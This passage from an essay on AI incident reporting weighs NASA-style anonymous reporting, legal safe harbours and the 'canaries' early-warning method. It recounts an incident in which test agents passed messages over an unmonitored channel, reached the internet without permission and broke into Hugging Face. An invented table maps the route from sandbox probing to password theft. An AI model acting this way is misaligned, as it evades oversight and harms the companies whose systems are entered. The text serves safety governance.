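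*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems from safety-critical industries, also treats the choice between a regulator and another agency as a central decision. NIST sets standards and doesn't punish companies, so it could fill the role NASA has in aviation reporting. The aviation system is also useful because pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report as individuals, without asking their employers. With a similar system for AI, an engineer who saw the message board in May could have reported it even if a manager thought it unimportant.

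Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI than in aviation. A report about a pilot who misread an altitude could come from any of thousands of flights, but a report about hundreds of agents sharing a software service during a test of hacking ability could come from only a few companies, and staff there would probably guess who wrote it. NASA's method would work better for common failures, such as an agent that deletes files, than for the unusual ones a council would most want to hear about.

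### Four objections

The agency could handle tens of thousands of reports a year. If companies sent 30,000 and each took half an hour to read, that would be 15,000 hours, or full-time work for eight or nine people. If the number grew fiftyfold as more people used agents, the agency would need more than 400 readers or would have to rely on AI for most of the sorting. With AI sorting, it would face the same problems with false alarms and missed cases as the companies' own monitors.

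Companies might also report every harmless oddity to look cooperative, or describe a serious case so blandly that nobody notices it. Both would be harder if companies had to fill in a form stating which safeguards failed, for how long, and how many were left. An agency could also let auditors examine a random sample of a company's logs. If the auditors found 20 near misses that met the reporting rules and the company had reported only four of them, it would probably be reporting about a fifth of all such cases. Ranking companies by their number of reports would be a mistake, because those that searched hardest for near misses would rank worst.

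Legal exposure is a stronger objection. Hoefer points out that a candid report may explain what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to file. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours backed by law. For a voluntary scheme, it also suggests a deposit that developers pay on joining and get back gradually as they take part in good faith.

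In November the White House task force recommended at least 12 months of leniency for companies that voluntarily report security flaws and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). The recommendation concerns companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, so it may not protect a developer whose own agent carried out an attack. A reasonable limit, taken from aviation, is to protect people who report honest mistakes but not to protect deliberate violations or accidents. Victims should still be able to sue using evidence from outside the report. A company that expects to lose such a case would still have a reason to stay quiet, so a safe harbour can't fully replace a duty to report.

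The most useful part of a warning often reveals the least about a company's trade secrets. In May, a warning that agents with impossible tasks had been leaving messages for each other in a shared software service would have helped other companies know what to check. It would not have revealed how OpenAI trains its models. Some causes are more sensitive. If a particular reward in training encouraged the behaviour, competitors could learn something valuable from a full explanation. The agency could keep that part confidential and publish the rest, but competitors would then know what to look for without knowing how to prevent it.

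### Warning signs chosen in advance

Easterly's council would start with the week's signals and ask what they might mean. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) instead start with an event that people fear or expect and choose its warning signs beforehand. They call these signs canaries, after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

Researchers using the method first ask experts in different fields which milestones lie on the way to the event. They then bring experts together to draw a causal map, in which an arrow from one milestone to another means that progress on the first makes progress on the second possible. Finally, they look for canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that everything later must pass through.

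One of the paper's two illustrations concerns election manipulation. People often stop talking to a social media bot once they realise what it is, so campaign operators might name poor language skills as the main obstacle. Progress in the relevant language skills would then be a warning sign, or canary. The other illustration concerns AI that matches an average adult at economically useful thinking. Cremer and Whittlestone took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts and drew the map themselves. They picked out three canaries, including flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations. They present the map as an example and say that only tracking its predictions can show how accurate the method is.

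The method was designed for AI progress, but a safety team could adapt it to accidents. Here is a small invented map of how agents might break into another company.

| Step | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| An agent keeps working on an impossible task | Searching for gaps in the sandbox; asking other agents for help |
| Agents share a channel that nobody monitors | Passing on passwords; dividing up the work; telling others about a way out |
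| An agent reaches the internet without permission | Finding exposed passwords; contacting outside servers |
| Agents hold another company's passwords | Entering that company's systems |

The unmonitored channel has the most outgoing arrows, and internet access is the bottleneck, so both would be canaries. OpenAI staff saw both in late May. If the company had agreed beforehand to stop a test when either one appeared, it could have acted without anyone foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face. This map is easy to draw in hindsight, after July 2026.

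Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge that their method needs someone to name the feared event first. It would miss a failure nobody had thought of, and it could miss a familiar failure that came about by an unexpected route. Even after OpenAI announced the break-in, METR's Ajeya Cotra assumed that the agents were trying to steal answers, and a map built on that assumption might have put its warning signs around the answer files. A canary can also appear too late. If the next steps come within hours, as they did once agents could run commands on Hugging Face's servers, a weekly meeting will come after the damage is done.

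An open-ended scan could pick up unusual events that fit no map, such as agents writing on a German wiki. But the people running it might talk themselves out of acting, because no prior agreement would force a decision. The scan would also tend to miss slow changes that never produce a striking event, such as staff checking an agent's work a little less each month. A map could include a measurable sign of this, such as the share of an agent's actions that a person reviews.

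A council could use both methods by keeping a list of signs that automatically trigger a pause and using its meetings to review reports that match none of them. If several of those reports described the same behaviour, the council could add it to the list.
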